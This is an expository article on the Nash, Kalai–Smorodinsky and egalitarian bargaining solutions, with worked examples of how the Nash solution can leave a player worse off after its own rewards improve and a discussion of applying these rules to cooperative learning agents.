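# Monotonicity in the Nash and egalitarian bargaining solutions when one player's rewards change

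## Bargaining problems and three ways to solve them

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies people who would all gain from an agreement but want different ones, such as a union and an employer negotiating pay or two states negotiating a tariff. A bargaining solution is a rule that selects one agreement based on the players' options and what each would get without a deal. John Nash (1950) proposed the best-known rule in *The Bargaining Problem*, which is to choose the agreement that maximizes the product of the players' gains. Suppose two players get nothing if they fail to agree and can choose among three plans: plan A, worth 0 to player 1 and 10 to player 2; plan B, worth 6 to each; and plan C, worth 10 to player 1 and 0 to player 2. The products are 0, 36 and 0, so Nash's rule selects plan B. If player 1's reward for plan A rises from 0 to 5, the product for plan A becomes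 50, so the rule selects plan A and player 1 gets 5 instead of 6.

Player 1 has lost because its own rewards improved. Monotonicity rules out such cases by requiring that nobody end up with less when the players' opportunities grow and their position without a deal stays the same. Nash's solution lacks this property. *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977) proposed the egalitarian solution, which has the property but requires comparing the two players' rewards in a common unit. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) offers a rule that satisfies a weaker form of monotonicity. Economists have argued over these rules for half a century. Researchers who train artificial agents to cooperate now face the same choice, since they have to write each agent's rewards as numbers and decide how to trade one agent's total against the other's.

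### Feasible sets and disagreement points

*Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs 2008) gives an example in which the European Union and a candidate country bargain over the tariff rate t, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on European imports while it prepares to join. If the talks fail, the old tariff stays and the candidate does not join. In one version, the Union's payoff from a deal is 2(1 − t), the candidate's is t, and each gets 0 if the talks fail. With the Union's payoff on the horizontal axis and the candidate's on the vertical axis, the payoffs from the possible tariffs form a straight line from (2, 0) to (0, 1).

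Besides agreeing on a tariff, the two sides can toss a coin between two tariffs, or between a tariff and giving up. The feasible set is the set of all payoff pairs the players can reach by agreement, including through such lotteries. Here it is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The point (0, 0) is the disagreement point, the payoffs they get if they reach no agreement. Kıbrıs notes that every other feasible point needs the consent of both players, whereas either player can bring about disagreement alone, so a player has no reason to accept less than the disagreement payoff.

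Lotteries make the feasible set convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A fair coin toss between (2, 0) and (0, 1) has an expected payoff of (1, 1/2), halfway along the line. The payoffs can be averaged this way because they are utilities of the kind John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced, scaled so that a person values a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. The theory also assumes that the set is closed and bounded, so that a largest product exists, and that some agreement is better than disagreement for both players. Most authors add free disposal, which lets players throw payoff away, so every point below a feasible one, down to the disagreement point, is feasible too.

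This stage leaves out much of the negotiation. A wage dispute that produced the same triangle as the tariff talks would get the same answer, whatever the history or merits of either. All the solutions below share this feature, and Kıbrıs reports that critics of the theory object to it.

### From reward functions to a bargaining problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and the rewards are given as numbers from the start. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, describes a bargaining problem directly as a set of payoffs and a disagreement point. Osborne and Rubinstein's standard textbook instead starts from physical agreements and the players' preferences over them.

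*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) uses the Markov game, the usual model of several learners in one environment. A Markov game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, probabilities for moving from state to state, and one reward function per player. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a joint policy π is one policy for each player. If both players follow π, player i's expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, is V<sub>i</sub>(π). Each joint policy gives one point, (V₁(π), V₂(π)), and the feasible set contains the points from all joint policies and from lotteries over them. The disagreement point is the one given by the fallback policies, which the players would follow without an agreement.

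In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) study a game in which two players each choose B or S. If both choose B they get (4, 1), if both choose S they get (2, 2), and if they choose differently both get 0. Here the lottery has to be shared. Players who each flip a private coin match on B a quarter of the time and on S a quarter of the time, so their expected rewards are only (1.5, 0.75), while a single coin that both can see gives (3, 1.5). With the shared coin and free disposal, the feasible set has corners (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 1), (2, 2) and (0, 2).

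The Pareto frontier consists of the feasible pairs at which no player can gain without another losing. In this game it is the slanted edge from (4, 1) to (2, 2). The vertical edge below (4, 1) belongs only to the weak Pareto frontier, the set of feasible pairs at which the players cannot both gain. At (4, 0.5), for instance, player 1 already has its maximum, but player 2 could gain another 0.5 without player 1 losing anything. The distinction matters because the egalitarian solution lies on such an edge in some problems.

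Bargaining problems also arise in larger environments. In *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (Shedlezki and Agmon, 2026), two agents travel across a network to separate destinations, and certain junctions delay them less if they pass through together. Several stable pairs of routes can exist, some quicker for one agent and some for the other, and Shedlezki and Agmon use standard bargaining solutions to choose among them.

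The choice of fallback is a contestable modelling decision. Stastny and colleagues use the mismatch payoff, (0, 0). Another candidate is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) discusses both this and the threat point, which Nash proposed in 1953. Under that proposal, each player picks a fallback action, knowing that the Nash solution will then start from the pair of actions picked. The resulting agreement can be worse for a player than a Nash equilibrium, even with only two players.

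### The three solutions

Write x = (x₁, x₂) for a feasible pair that leaves neither player below the disagreement point d = (d₁, d₂).

The Nash solution is the feasible point x that maximises (x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂). Points with the same product lie on a hyperbola that bends towards d, and a larger product moves the hyperbola outwards. The solution is the last feasible point the hyperbola touches as it moves outwards. There is only one such point because the feasible set is convex.

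The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution uses each player's ideal payoff a<sub>i</sub>, the most that player could get in any agreement that leaves no one below the disagreement point d. The solution is the highest feasible x at which (x₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂), so each player gets the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Geometrically, it is the point where a straight line from d towards (a₁, a₂), which is usually infeasible, leaves the feasible set.

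The egalitarian solution is the highest feasible x at which x₁ − d₁ = x₂ − d₂. The line now leaves d at 45 degrees, whatever the shape of the set. With free disposal, this is the same as maximizing the smaller of the two gains. Without free disposal, the line can miss the efficient part of the set. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (2012) presents an algorithm that computes the egalitarian point for the games described above. The algorithm therefore checks three candidates: the best point for player 1, the best point for player 2, and the highest crossing of the line.

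The slanted side of the tariff triangle is x₁ + 2x₂ = 2. On this side, the product x₁x₂ equals x₁(2 − x₁)/2, which is largest at x₁ = 1, so the Nash solution is (1, 1/2). The ideal payoffs are 2 and 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky line is x₁ = 2x₂, which meets the slanted side at the same point. The egalitarian solution requires equal gains, so x₁ = x₂ and 3x₁ = 2, which gives (2/3, 2/3). The corresponding tariff rate is one half under Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky and two thirds under the egalitarian rule.

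The three solutions give different outcomes in Nash's own example, in which Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money. Given the value Nash assigns each object for each of them, his solution has Bill trade a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The product would fall to 56 if Bill kept the ball (gains of 14 and 4) and to 42 if Jack kept the knife (gains of 6 and 7). The egalitarian solution equalizes expected gains at 6.75 through a lottery in which Jack keeps the knife with probability 7/8. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes expected gains proportional to the players' ideal gains, which are 18 for Bill and 8.5 for Jack, so Jack keeps the knife with probability of about 1/7.

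| Problem, with disagreement at (0, 0) | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff triangle, from Kıbrıs | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (0.67, 0.67) |
| Agreements worth (4, 1) and (2, 2), from Stastny and colleagues | (3, 1.5) | (3, 1.5) | (2, 2) |
| Agreements worth (15, 10) and (1, 11), from Stastny and colleagues | (15, 10) | (13.8, 10.1) | (10.3, 10.3) |
| Bill and Jack's swap, from Nash | (12, 5) | (11.2, 5.3) | (6.75, 6.75) |

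The payoffs in the game with agreements (4, 1) and (2, 2) are exactly three times those of the triangle, because its frontier is part of the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 6. The game with agreements (15, 10) and (1, 11) is the awkward one for the egalitarian rule, because player 1 gives up about 4.7 units so that player 2 can gain a third of a unit.

All three solutions depend on the disagreement point. If the Union were guaranteed 0.5 without a deal, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions on the triangle would both move to (1.25, 0.375), and the egalitarian solution would move to (1, 0.5).

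### Nash's theorem

Nash listed conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and proved that only one rule, maximizing the product of the players' gains, meets them all. The standard version now has four conditions.

- *Pareto optimality*: the solution lies on the Pareto frontier.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping the players leaves the feasible set and the disagreement point unchanged, both players get the same.
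- *Scale invariance*: multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive constant does not change which outcome the players end up with. Adding a constant to them makes no difference either.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: removing options that were not chosen does not change the choice.

Nash (1950) lists only three numbered conditions on the solution because he built scale invariance into the set-up. In his set-up, utility functions that differ only by a positive factor represent the same preferences. His version of Pareto optimality is the weak one, which excludes only points at which both players could do better.

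The Nash solution is easily shown to satisfy all four. Proving that no other solution does is harder. Let x be the product-maximising point of any problem. By scale invariance, we can shift the payoffs so that disagreement is at (0, 0) and choose each player's unit so that x becomes (1, 1). We also leave out any points below disagreement. In these units no feasible pair has a product above 1.

No feasible pair can have a sum above 2, as Demuynck (2026) proves in *Bargaining Solutions*. Suppose some feasible y had y₁ + y₂ = 2 + ε, with ε greater than zero. By convexity, the point a small fraction α of the way from (1, 1) to y is also feasible, and its product is 1 + αε + α²(y₁ − 1)(y₂ − 1). For small enough α, the last term is smaller in size than αε, so the product exceeds 1, which contradicts the choice of x. In Bill and Jack's case, after dividing Bill's gains by 12 and Jack's by 5, the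 sum is 1.9 for the swap in which Jack keeps the knife and just under 1.97 for the one in which Bill keeps the ball.

The feasible set lies inside the triangle of non-negative pairs with a sum of at most 2. This triangle is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality force its solution to be (1, 1). The feasible set also contains (1, 1), so by independence of irrelevant alternatives its solution is (1, 1) too. In the old units, this solution is x.

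We can also use the bound on the sum to interpret the product. Compared with the Nash solution, any agreement that raises one player's gain by some percentage cuts the other's by at least the same percentage.

On the tariff triangle, the last axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is not needed. Halving the Union's payoffs makes the triangle symmetric, so any rule that is efficient, symmetric and scale invariant gives (1, 1/2). Kalai–Smorodinsky therefore agrees with Nash there, while the egalitarian rule, which lacks scale invariance, does not. Dropping symmetry instead leaves a family of weighted solutions, which maximise (x₁ − d₁)<sup>β</sup>(x₂ − d₂)<sup>1−β</sup> for some β between 0 and 1. On the triangle they give (2β, 1 − β), and economists usually read β as player 1's bargaining power.

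Independence of irrelevant alternatives has drawn most of the criticism. Nash argued that if two people agree a bargain is fair given all their options, they should be willing to rule out some other bargains, and doing so should not change which bargain is fair. But if the triangle is cut so that the Union can get at most 1, the Nash solution stays at (1, 1/2), which gives the Union its new ideal payoff and the candidate only half of its own. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (2/3, 2/3). Kalai and Smorodinsky disagreed with Nash about whether such lost prospects should affect the solution, and they replaced his axiom with a monotonicity condition.

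### Prediction and recommendation

A bargaining solution can be a prediction of what bargainers will do or a recommendation about what they ought to do. Nash uses it both ways. He defines a solution as the satisfaction each individual "should expect to get from the situation", assuming that the two are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's tastes. A few pages later, he says the solution represents agreements both might accept as "fair bargains". According to Kıbrıs, a rule read as a prediction is good if it describes real negotiations well, while a rule read normatively is an arbitrator's verdict and is good if the parties find it useful in reaching agreements they want.

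The same axiom can need a different defence depending on whether a solution is read as a prediction of what bargainers will do or as advice to an arbitrator. Pareto optimality is reasonable under both readings, because rational bargainers will not settle while both can still gain, and an arbitrator should not choose an outcome that leaves such gains unused. Independence of irrelevant alternatives is easier to defend as advice. Vartiainen (2012), in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, finds it particularly suitable for an arbitrator, who ranks outcomes much as a single decision-maker would. He also reports the objection that in real bargaining an option nobody takes may still give a player leverage.

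The strongest support for the predictive reading comes from models of haggling that don't assume the axioms. In Ariel Rubinstein's game of alternating offers, one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or makes a counter-proposal after a delay, which reduces the value of any later deal. Suppose each round of delay multiplies both payoffs on the tariff triangle by 0.9. In equilibrium the Union proposes about (1.05, 0.47) and the candidate proposes about (0.95, 0.53). Each offer leaves the other side indifferent between accepting and waiting one round to make its own proposal. The two offers have the same product of payoffs and lie on either side of the Nash solution, (1, 1/2). As the delay between rounds shrinks, both offers approach that solution. Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky proved in 1986 that this convergence to the Nash solution holds in general when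 the players are equally patient. With unequal patience, the outcome tends to a weighted Nash solution that favours the more patient player.

This evidence depends on a model in which rational players know each other's preferences and lose by waiting, and it concerns only the Nash solution. Vartiainen considers the egalitarian solution hard to justify on behavioural grounds because it changes with the units of payoff, whereas a bargainer's conduct should not. This objection does not apply to an arbitrator who has reason to treat one unit of reward as worth the same to both players.

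## What monotonicity requires, and which reward changes it covers

A monotonicity condition compares the payoffs that one solution gives in two bargaining problems. Here, the two problems have the same disagreement point d, and the feasible set T of one contains the feasible set S of the other. F<sub>i</sub>(S, d) is the payoff that a solution F gives player i when the feasible set is S. The three standard conditions, as Kıbrıs defines them, differ in which enlargements of S they cover and whose payoffs must not fall.

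- *Strong monotonicity*: whenever T contains S, F<sub>i</sub>(T, d) ≥ F<sub>i</sub>(S, d) for every player i.
- *Individual monotonicity*: whenever T contains S and every player other than i has the same ideal payoff in both, F<sub>i</sub>(T, d) ≥ F<sub>i</sub>(S, d).
- *Restricted monotonicity*: whenever T contains S and all players have the same ideal payoffs in both, F<sub>i</sub>(T, d) ≥ F<sub>i</sub>(S, d) for every player i.

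The plans are again worth (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0), and disagreement is worth (0, 0), so each player's ideal payoff is 10. Adding a plan worth (8, 8) leaves both ideal payoffs at 10, so all three conditions apply. Adding a plan worth (16, 2) instead raises only player 1's ideal payoff. Individual monotonicity then requires that player 1's payoff not fall, strong monotonicity requires that neither player's payoff fall, and restricted monotonicity does not apply. Adding a plan worth (12, 12) instead raises both ideal payoffs, so only strong monotonicity applies.

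Strong monotonicity implies individual monotonicity because it covers every enlargement of the feasible set. Roth points out in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* that individual monotonicity implies restricted monotonicity. This is because the individual condition applies to each player when nobody's ideal payoff changes.

Neither converse holds. Serial dictatorship, which gives player 1 its ideal payoff and then gives player 2 as much as it can get alongside that, is individually monotone but not strongly monotone. On the square of all payoff pairs between 0 and 1, it selects (1, 1). If the players can also agree on (2, 0), it selects (2, 0), and player 2's payoff falls from 1 to 0. The rule is still individually monotone because player 2 can lose only when player 1's ideal payoff rises. Kıbrıs lists serial dictatorship as strongly monotone, but that is true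 only for problems in which player 1's best agreement leaves player 2 with no more than its disagreement payoff.

A rule that meets only the restricted condition is more contrived. With disagreement at (0, 0), one such rule selects the highest feasible point at which x₁/x₂ = a₂/a₁, so the player with the larger ideal payoff gets less. Enlarging the feasible set without changing the ideal payoffs can only move the solution outwards along the same line. On the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the rule gives (0.5, 0.5). If the second corner moves out to (2, 0), it gives (0.4, 0.8), so player 1's payoff falls even though player 2's ideal payoff is still 1. This rule is not scale invariant. Among two-player rules that are Pareto optimal, symmetric and scale invariant, the two conditions are equivalent, because Kalai–Smorodinsky is the only such rule that meets either one.

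### More goods and better fallbacks

Resource monotonicity is a related requirement that nobody's payoff falls when the stock of goods being divided grows. Extra goods enlarge the feasible set, so a strongly monotone solution is also resource monotone. The converse fails because feasible sets can also grow in ways that extra goods could not produce.

*Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* (1988) shows that when two people share one good, neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes anyone worse off if there is more of it. With two or more goods, either solution can make someone worse off. Suppose two bakers share 12 kg of flour and 12 kg of sugar, and each baker's payoff is the number of batches baked. Baker 1 needs 1 kg of flour and 2 kg of sugar per batch, and baker 2 needs 2 kg of flour and 1 kg of sugar. Both solutions give them 4 batches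 each. If another 12 kg of sugar arrives, only flour is scarce, and both solutions give baker 1 6 batches and baker 2 only 3. Baker 2's loss under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is consistent with individual monotonicity, because baker 1's ideal payoff has doubled from 6 to 12.

Disagreement-point monotonicity requires that if one player's fallback improves while the feasible set stays the same, that player's payoff does not fall. Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, found that the best-known solutions meet this requirement, although with three or more players another player may gain as well.

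Under the Nash solution, a player's payoff can stay the same when its fallback improves. Rachmilevitch (2010), in *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity*, shows that the Nash solution guarantees only that the player gets no less, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution always gives the player strictly more unless both players can already have their ideal payoffs at once. For example, with the plans worth (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0), raising player 1's fallback from 0 to 1 leaves the Nash solution at (6, 6), where the frontier has a corner. The same change moves the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to about (6.3, 5.5) and the egalitarian solution to (6.4, 5.4).

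Player 2 loses in the last two cases, but this violates no monotonicity condition on the feasible set, because the set has not grown. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) even has an axiom requiring such losses, under which each player's payoff must fall strictly as any other player's fallback improves. The axiom helps single out the weighted egalitarian solutions, which keep the players' gains in a fixed ratio.

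### Free disposal

Raising a reward moves a point, so unlike adding an option, it can make the old point infeasible. Suppose two players can do a joint job worth 2 to each, or refuse and get nothing. With lotteries, the feasible set is the line segment from (0, 0) to (2, 2). If player 1's reward for the job rises to 6, the set becomes the segment from (0, 0) to (6, 2). The two segments meet only at (0, 0), so the new set does not contain the old one and none of the three conditions applies.

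With free disposal, the old set is the square of all pairs up to (2, 2), and the new set is the rectangle of all pairs up to (6, 2). The rectangle contains the square, so the players can still reach (2, 2) if player 1 throws away 4. The egalitarian solution stays at (2, 2) after the reward increase. Without free disposal, it would fall to (0, 0), the only point where the 45-degree line meets the new segment.

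Thomson (2022) notes in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* that the Nash solution does not change when we add all the points that free disposal would make feasible. This is because throwing payoff away can never increase the product of the gains.

Individual monotonicity also doesn't need free disposal if we state it as Kalai and Smorodinsky did. Their version, as Rachmilevitch gives it, uses the most that player 1 can get for each payoff player 2 might have. If this maximum is nowhere lower than before and player 2's ideal payoff is unchanged, player 1 must not lose. Raising player 1's reward for one outcome never lowers this maximum. If the reward rises by δ, any lottery that paid (x₁, x₂) and gives the outcome probability q now pays (x₁ + qδ, x₂). So the protection for the player whose reward rose does not depend on free disposal, but the protection that strong monotonicity gives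 the other player does.

Some economic models have free disposal built in. In Chen and Maskin (1999), *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments*, two agents divide a stock of inputs, and each produces on its own with its share. They can leave inputs unused, and each agent's payoff varies continuously with its inputs, starting from zero. An agent can therefore lower its payoff to any level down to zero by taking less.

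Learning agents can do the same if they have an action that lowers their own reward and changes nothing for anyone else. An agent might leave behind coins that no other agent can reach, or stand idle once the shared work is finished. The action must be able to waste at least as much reward as the increase, and agents can waste smaller amounts by taking it only some of the time.

Many small games have no such action. In the B-or-S game from Stastny and colleagues, where matching on B pays (4, 1) and matching on S pays (2, 2), the only way to throw away reward is to mismatch, which lowers both players' rewards. If player 1's reward for S rises from 2 to 3, the agents can get (3, 2) but can no longer get exactly (2, 2). When player 1 gets 2, player 2 can now get at most 4/3. A designer can ensure free disposal by giving each agent an action that lowers its own reward and does nothing else.

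### Six ways to change one player's rewards

The table assumes free disposal. Only player 1's rewards change, except that a new agreement also has a payoff for player 2. Unless the disagreement payoff itself changes, disagreement is initially worth 0 to both players, and every agreement is worth at least that much to each.

| Change | Feasible set | Conditions that apply |
|---|---|---|
| A new agreement becomes possible | Grows, or stays the same | Strong; the others if the new agreement leaves the relevant ideal payoffs alone |
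| Higher reward for one existing agreement | Grows, or stays the same | Strong; individual, for player 1; restricted, if player 1's ideal payoff stays the same |
| All rewards multiplied by a constant above 1 | Stretches along player 1's axis, so it grows | Strong; individual, for player 1 |
| The same constant added to every reward, including the fallback | Shifts together with the disagreement point | None |
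| Different curvature | Can grow, shrink, stay the same or do none of these | Depends on how the new payoffs are scaled |
| Better fallback | Stays the same | None, but disagreement-point monotonicity does |

In a Markov game, giving one agent a new action adds joint policies the agents can agree on and removes none, so the feasible set cannot shrink. The disagreement point may still move. If the designer sets it at a Nash equilibrium, the new action can change that equilibrium, and the monotonicity conditions then no longer apply.

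**Higher reward for one agreement.** Raising player 1's reward for the plan worth (0, 10) to 5 leaves both ideal payoffs at 10. The Nash solution's move from (6, 6) to (5, 10) therefore violates even restricted monotonicity. If player 1 had preferred disagreement to the plan before the increase, the increase could raise player 2's ideal payoff, because player 1 would now accept a plan they would have refused. Individual monotonicity would then not rule out a lower payoff for player 1.

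In reinforcement learning, designers usually attach rewards to an action in a state, and many joint policies may reach that state. If the reward rises by δ, player 1's expected return from a joint policy π rises by δ times the expected discounted number of times π takes that action in that state. The points in the feasible set therefore move by different amounts. If the fallback policies also use the action, the disagreement point moves too. The reward change then both enlarges the set of agreements and improves the fallback, and strong monotonicity does not cover that combination.

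**Multiplying rewards.** If player 1's disagreement payoff is 2, doubling all its rewards makes the disagreement payoff 4, which violates the condition that d stays the same. We can avoid this by measuring every payoff as a gain over disagreement. This works for any translation-invariant solution, meaning one where adding a constant to one player's payoffs, including the disagreement payoff, adds the same constant to its solution payoff. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions are all translation invariant. When payoffs are measured as gains, the doubled problem contains the original one.

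**Adding a constant.** In a game that never ends, with a discount factor of 0.9, giving player 1 a bonus of 0.1 per step adds exactly 1 to each of their returns. The feasible set and the disagreement point both shift by 1 in player 1's payoff, so a translation-invariant solution leaves every player's gains unchanged. If the game can end at different times, the bonus adds different amounts to different outcomes. Without discounting, for example, it adds 0.5 to an agreement that takes five steps and 1 to a fallback that takes ten, so player 1's gain from agreeing falls by 0.5.

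**Curvature.** Kıbrıs compares a candidate country whose payoff is the tariff rate t with one whose payoff is √t, while the Union's payoff is 1 − t. The second candidate is more averse to risk. Its payoff is still 0 at t = 0 and 1 at t = 1 but is higher in between, so the feasible set grows and the ideal payoffs stay the same. All three conditions apply. A payoff of √t/2 represents the same attitude to gambles as √t, but it is higher than t only when t is below 1/4. Neither feasible set then contains the other, and no condition applies. If the candidate likes risk and has payoff t², the feasible set does not change. A lottery between t = 0 and t = 1 gives both players at least as much as any tariff in between, so lotteries fill in the original triangle.

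### Payoffs and shares

The monotonicity conditions compare payoffs, and a player's payoff can fall while its share of the goods stays the same. Chen and Maskin give an example in which two agents always split one unit of a good equally. At first, agent 1's payoff from an amount x is x, and agent 2's is 2x up to x = 1/3 and (x + 1)/2 beyond that, so the equal split gives them 1/2 and 3/4. Then agent 1 becomes more productive, with payoff 2x, and agent 2 less productive, with payoff x. The feasible set grows, but agent 2's payoff falls to 1/2.

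The equal split therefore fails strong monotonicity, although agent 2 still gets half the goods and loses only because it now produces less from them. Chen and Maskin propose a weaker condition, technological monotonicity, which requires that nobody loses when every agent's payoff from each amount of goods rises or stays the same. The equal split satisfies it. Technological monotonicity is the more relevant condition when one player's rewards for existing outcomes rise, because it excludes enlargements in which another player's rewards fall.

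A player's payoff can also rise while its share shrinks. In the tariff talks, doubling the Union's payoff from 1 − t to 2(1 − t) raises both the egalitarian tariff and each side's payoff from 1/2 to 2/3. This counts as a gain for the Union under strong monotonicity, but its exporters now pay a higher tariff, and the Union would prefer the old tariff on either payoff scale.

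## How the Nash solution can punish an improvement

Suppose two players can agree on outcome X, worth 20 to player 1 and 0 to player 2; outcome Y, worth 0 to player 1 and 20 to player 2; or outcome Z, worth 15 to each. Both get 0 if they fail to agree. The product of their gains is 0 for X and Y and 225 for Z. No lottery over the outcomes gives a higher product, so the Nash solution selects Z.

If player 2's reward for X rises from 0 to 14 and nothing else changes, the product for X becomes 280. Again, no lottery gives a higher product, so the Nash solution selects X. Player 1's payoff rises from 15 to 20, but player 2's falls from 15 to 14, even though the only change was an increase in player 2's own reward.

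Kalai and Smorodinsky used this example against Nash's solution in 1975, with smaller payoffs. *Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution to Bargaining Problems* (2015), a set of reading notes on their paper, gives the numbers. The first feasible set has corners at (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0), and the second has corners at (0, 1), (1, 0.7) and (1, 0). Multiplying every payoff by 20 gives X, Y and Z, and this makes no difference because the Nash solution is scale invariant. The point (0.75, 0.75) is no longer a corner of the second set because the players can do better with a lottery. Choosing (1, 0.7) with probability 3/4 and (0, 1) otherwise gives them expected payoffs of (0.75, 0.775).

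Kalai and Smorodinsky thought player 2 had good reason to demand more in the second problem, because player 2 can now get more whatever player 1 insists on. On the larger scale, the most player 2 can get rises from 16.7 to 17 if player 1 insists on 10, from 15 to 15.5 if player 1 insists on 15, and from 6 to 14.6 if player 1 insists on 18. Both ideal payoffs stay at 20, so the Nash solution violates even restricted monotonicity here. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions both move from (15, 15) to about (15.4, 15.4).

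The loss can occur even if Z remains efficient. In *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017) draw a feasible set that grows so that the Nash solution moves from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.65), while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution stays at (0.7, 0.7). Since the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is Pareto optimal for two players, the old agreement is still on the Pareto frontier, yet player 2's payoff under the Nash solution falls from 0.7 to 0.65.

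### Player 2's payoff as its reward for X rises

Let x be player 2's reward for X, and let it rise gradually from 0 instead of jumping to 14.

| Player 2's reward for X | Probability of X in the agreement (otherwise Z) | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 10.5 | 0.17 | 15.8 | 14.25 |
| 11 | 0.375 | 16.875 | 13.5 |
| 11.5 | 0.64 | 18.2 | 12.75 |
| 12 | 1 | 20 | 12 |
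| 14 | 1 | 20 | 14 |
| 15 | 1 | 20 | 15 |
| 18 | 1 | 20 | 18 |

As x rises to 10, the feasible set grows but the agreement stays at Z. Between 10 and 12, the agreement is a lottery between Z and X, and the probability of X rises from 0 to 1. Player 2's payoff is then 30 − 1.5x, so player 2 loses 1.5 units for each unit increase in x. From x = 12 on, the players choose X for certain and player 2 gets x, which returns to the original payoff of 15 only when x reaches 15.

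Any reward strictly between 10 and 15 therefore leaves player 2 worse off than a reward of 0 would, so player 2 has a reason to hide the improvement. An increase to 14 lowers player 2's payoff by 1 if the reward was initially 0, but raises it by 2 if the reward was initially 12.

If the players cannot use lotteries, the Nash solution switches abruptly from Z to X when 20x exceeds 225, which happens when x passes 11.25. At that point player 2's payoff drops from 15 to 11.25, then rises with x as before.

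Player 2 gains if the same 14 units are added to its reward for Z or Y instead. If its reward for Z rises from 15 to 29, the players stay at Z and player 2 gains all 14 units. If its reward for Y rises from 20 to 34, the agreement becomes a lottery between Z and Y worth about (13.4, 17). Player 2 then gains 2, and player 1, whose rewards have not changed, loses about 1.6. Raising player 2's reward for Y further lowers player 1's payoff until it reaches 10, when Y is worth 60 to player 2. X, player 1's favourite, is the only outcome for which a higher reward to player 2 can leave player 2 worse off.

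### Trading one percentage against another

For small changes, the product of two numbers rises when one grows by a larger percentage than the other shrinks. So we can find the Nash solution by moving along the Pareto frontier in player 1's favour for as long as player 1's percentage gain exceeds player 2's percentage loss. We stop when the two are equal, or at a corner beyond which the gain would be smaller than the loss.

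At Z both players have 15. Moving all the way to X would raise player 1's payoff by 5, or a third, and lower player 2's by 15 − x. When x = 0, player 2 loses 3% for every 1% that player 1 gains on the first small step toward X, so the players stay at Z. When x = 10, player 2 loses exactly 1% for each 1% that player 1 gains on that step, and when x = 14, only 0.2%. The more player 2 likes X, the less player 2 loses by moving toward it, and the further the Nash solution requires player 2 to move.

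The lotteries appear because the percentages change as the probability of X rises. Each further unit is a smaller percentage of player 1's growing payoff and a larger percentage of player 2's shrinking payoff. At x = 11 the players stop raising the probability at 3/8, where player 1 has 16.875 and player 2 has 13.5. If they moved further along the frontier, player 2 would lose 0.8 units for each unit player 1 gained, and each of these changes is 5.9% of that player's payoff.

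The geometry of the frontier also shows why player 2's payoff falls and by how much. Suppose the frontier is the straight line u₂ = b − m·u₁, where u₁ and u₂ are the players' payoffs and b is the height at which the line meets player 2's axis. The product u₁(b − m·u₁) is largest at u₁ = b/(2m), where u₂ = b/2, so a drop in b lowers player 2's payoff by half as much. If only part of the frontier is straight and the Nash solution lies on that part, the same calculation works with the line extended to the axis.

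Between x = 10 and x = 12, the Nash solution lies on the edge from Z to X. Raising x lifts the X end of this edge while Z stays fixed, so the edge's extension meets player 2's axis at a lower point: 30 when x = 10, 27 when x = 11 and 24 when x = 12. Player 2's payoff is half of that value, so it falls from 15 to 13.5 to 12.

The extended line has no connection with what player 2 can really get, which is at most 20 throughout. Roth attributes this to independence of irrelevant alternatives. Because the Nash solution satisfies that axiom, it does not respond to the range of feasible outcomes, which the ideal payoffs summarise. At x = 14, for example, removing every agreement that pays player 2 more than 14 would leave a rectangle in which (20, 14) gives both players their ideal payoffs. Player 2 gets 14 under the Nash solution in both problems, although its ideal payoff falls from 20 to 14.

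### A test for small improvements

The percentage trade also shows when a small improvement hurts the player who receives it. Suppose the Pareto frontier is a smooth curve u₂ = f(u), where u is player 1's payoff, and disagreement is worth 0 to both players. The improvement raises player 2's payoff at each point by a small fraction εk(u), so the new frontier is f(u)(1 + εk(u)). If k is constant, all of player 2's payoffs rise by the same percentage. If k increases with u, they rise by a larger percentage at agreements that are better for player 1.

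Maximising the product u·f(u) is the same as maximising its logarithm, ln u + ln f(u). At the maximum the slope is zero, so 1/u = −f′/f. The left side is player 1's proportional gain from one more unit and the right side is player 2's proportional loss, so the two are equal at the Nash solution.

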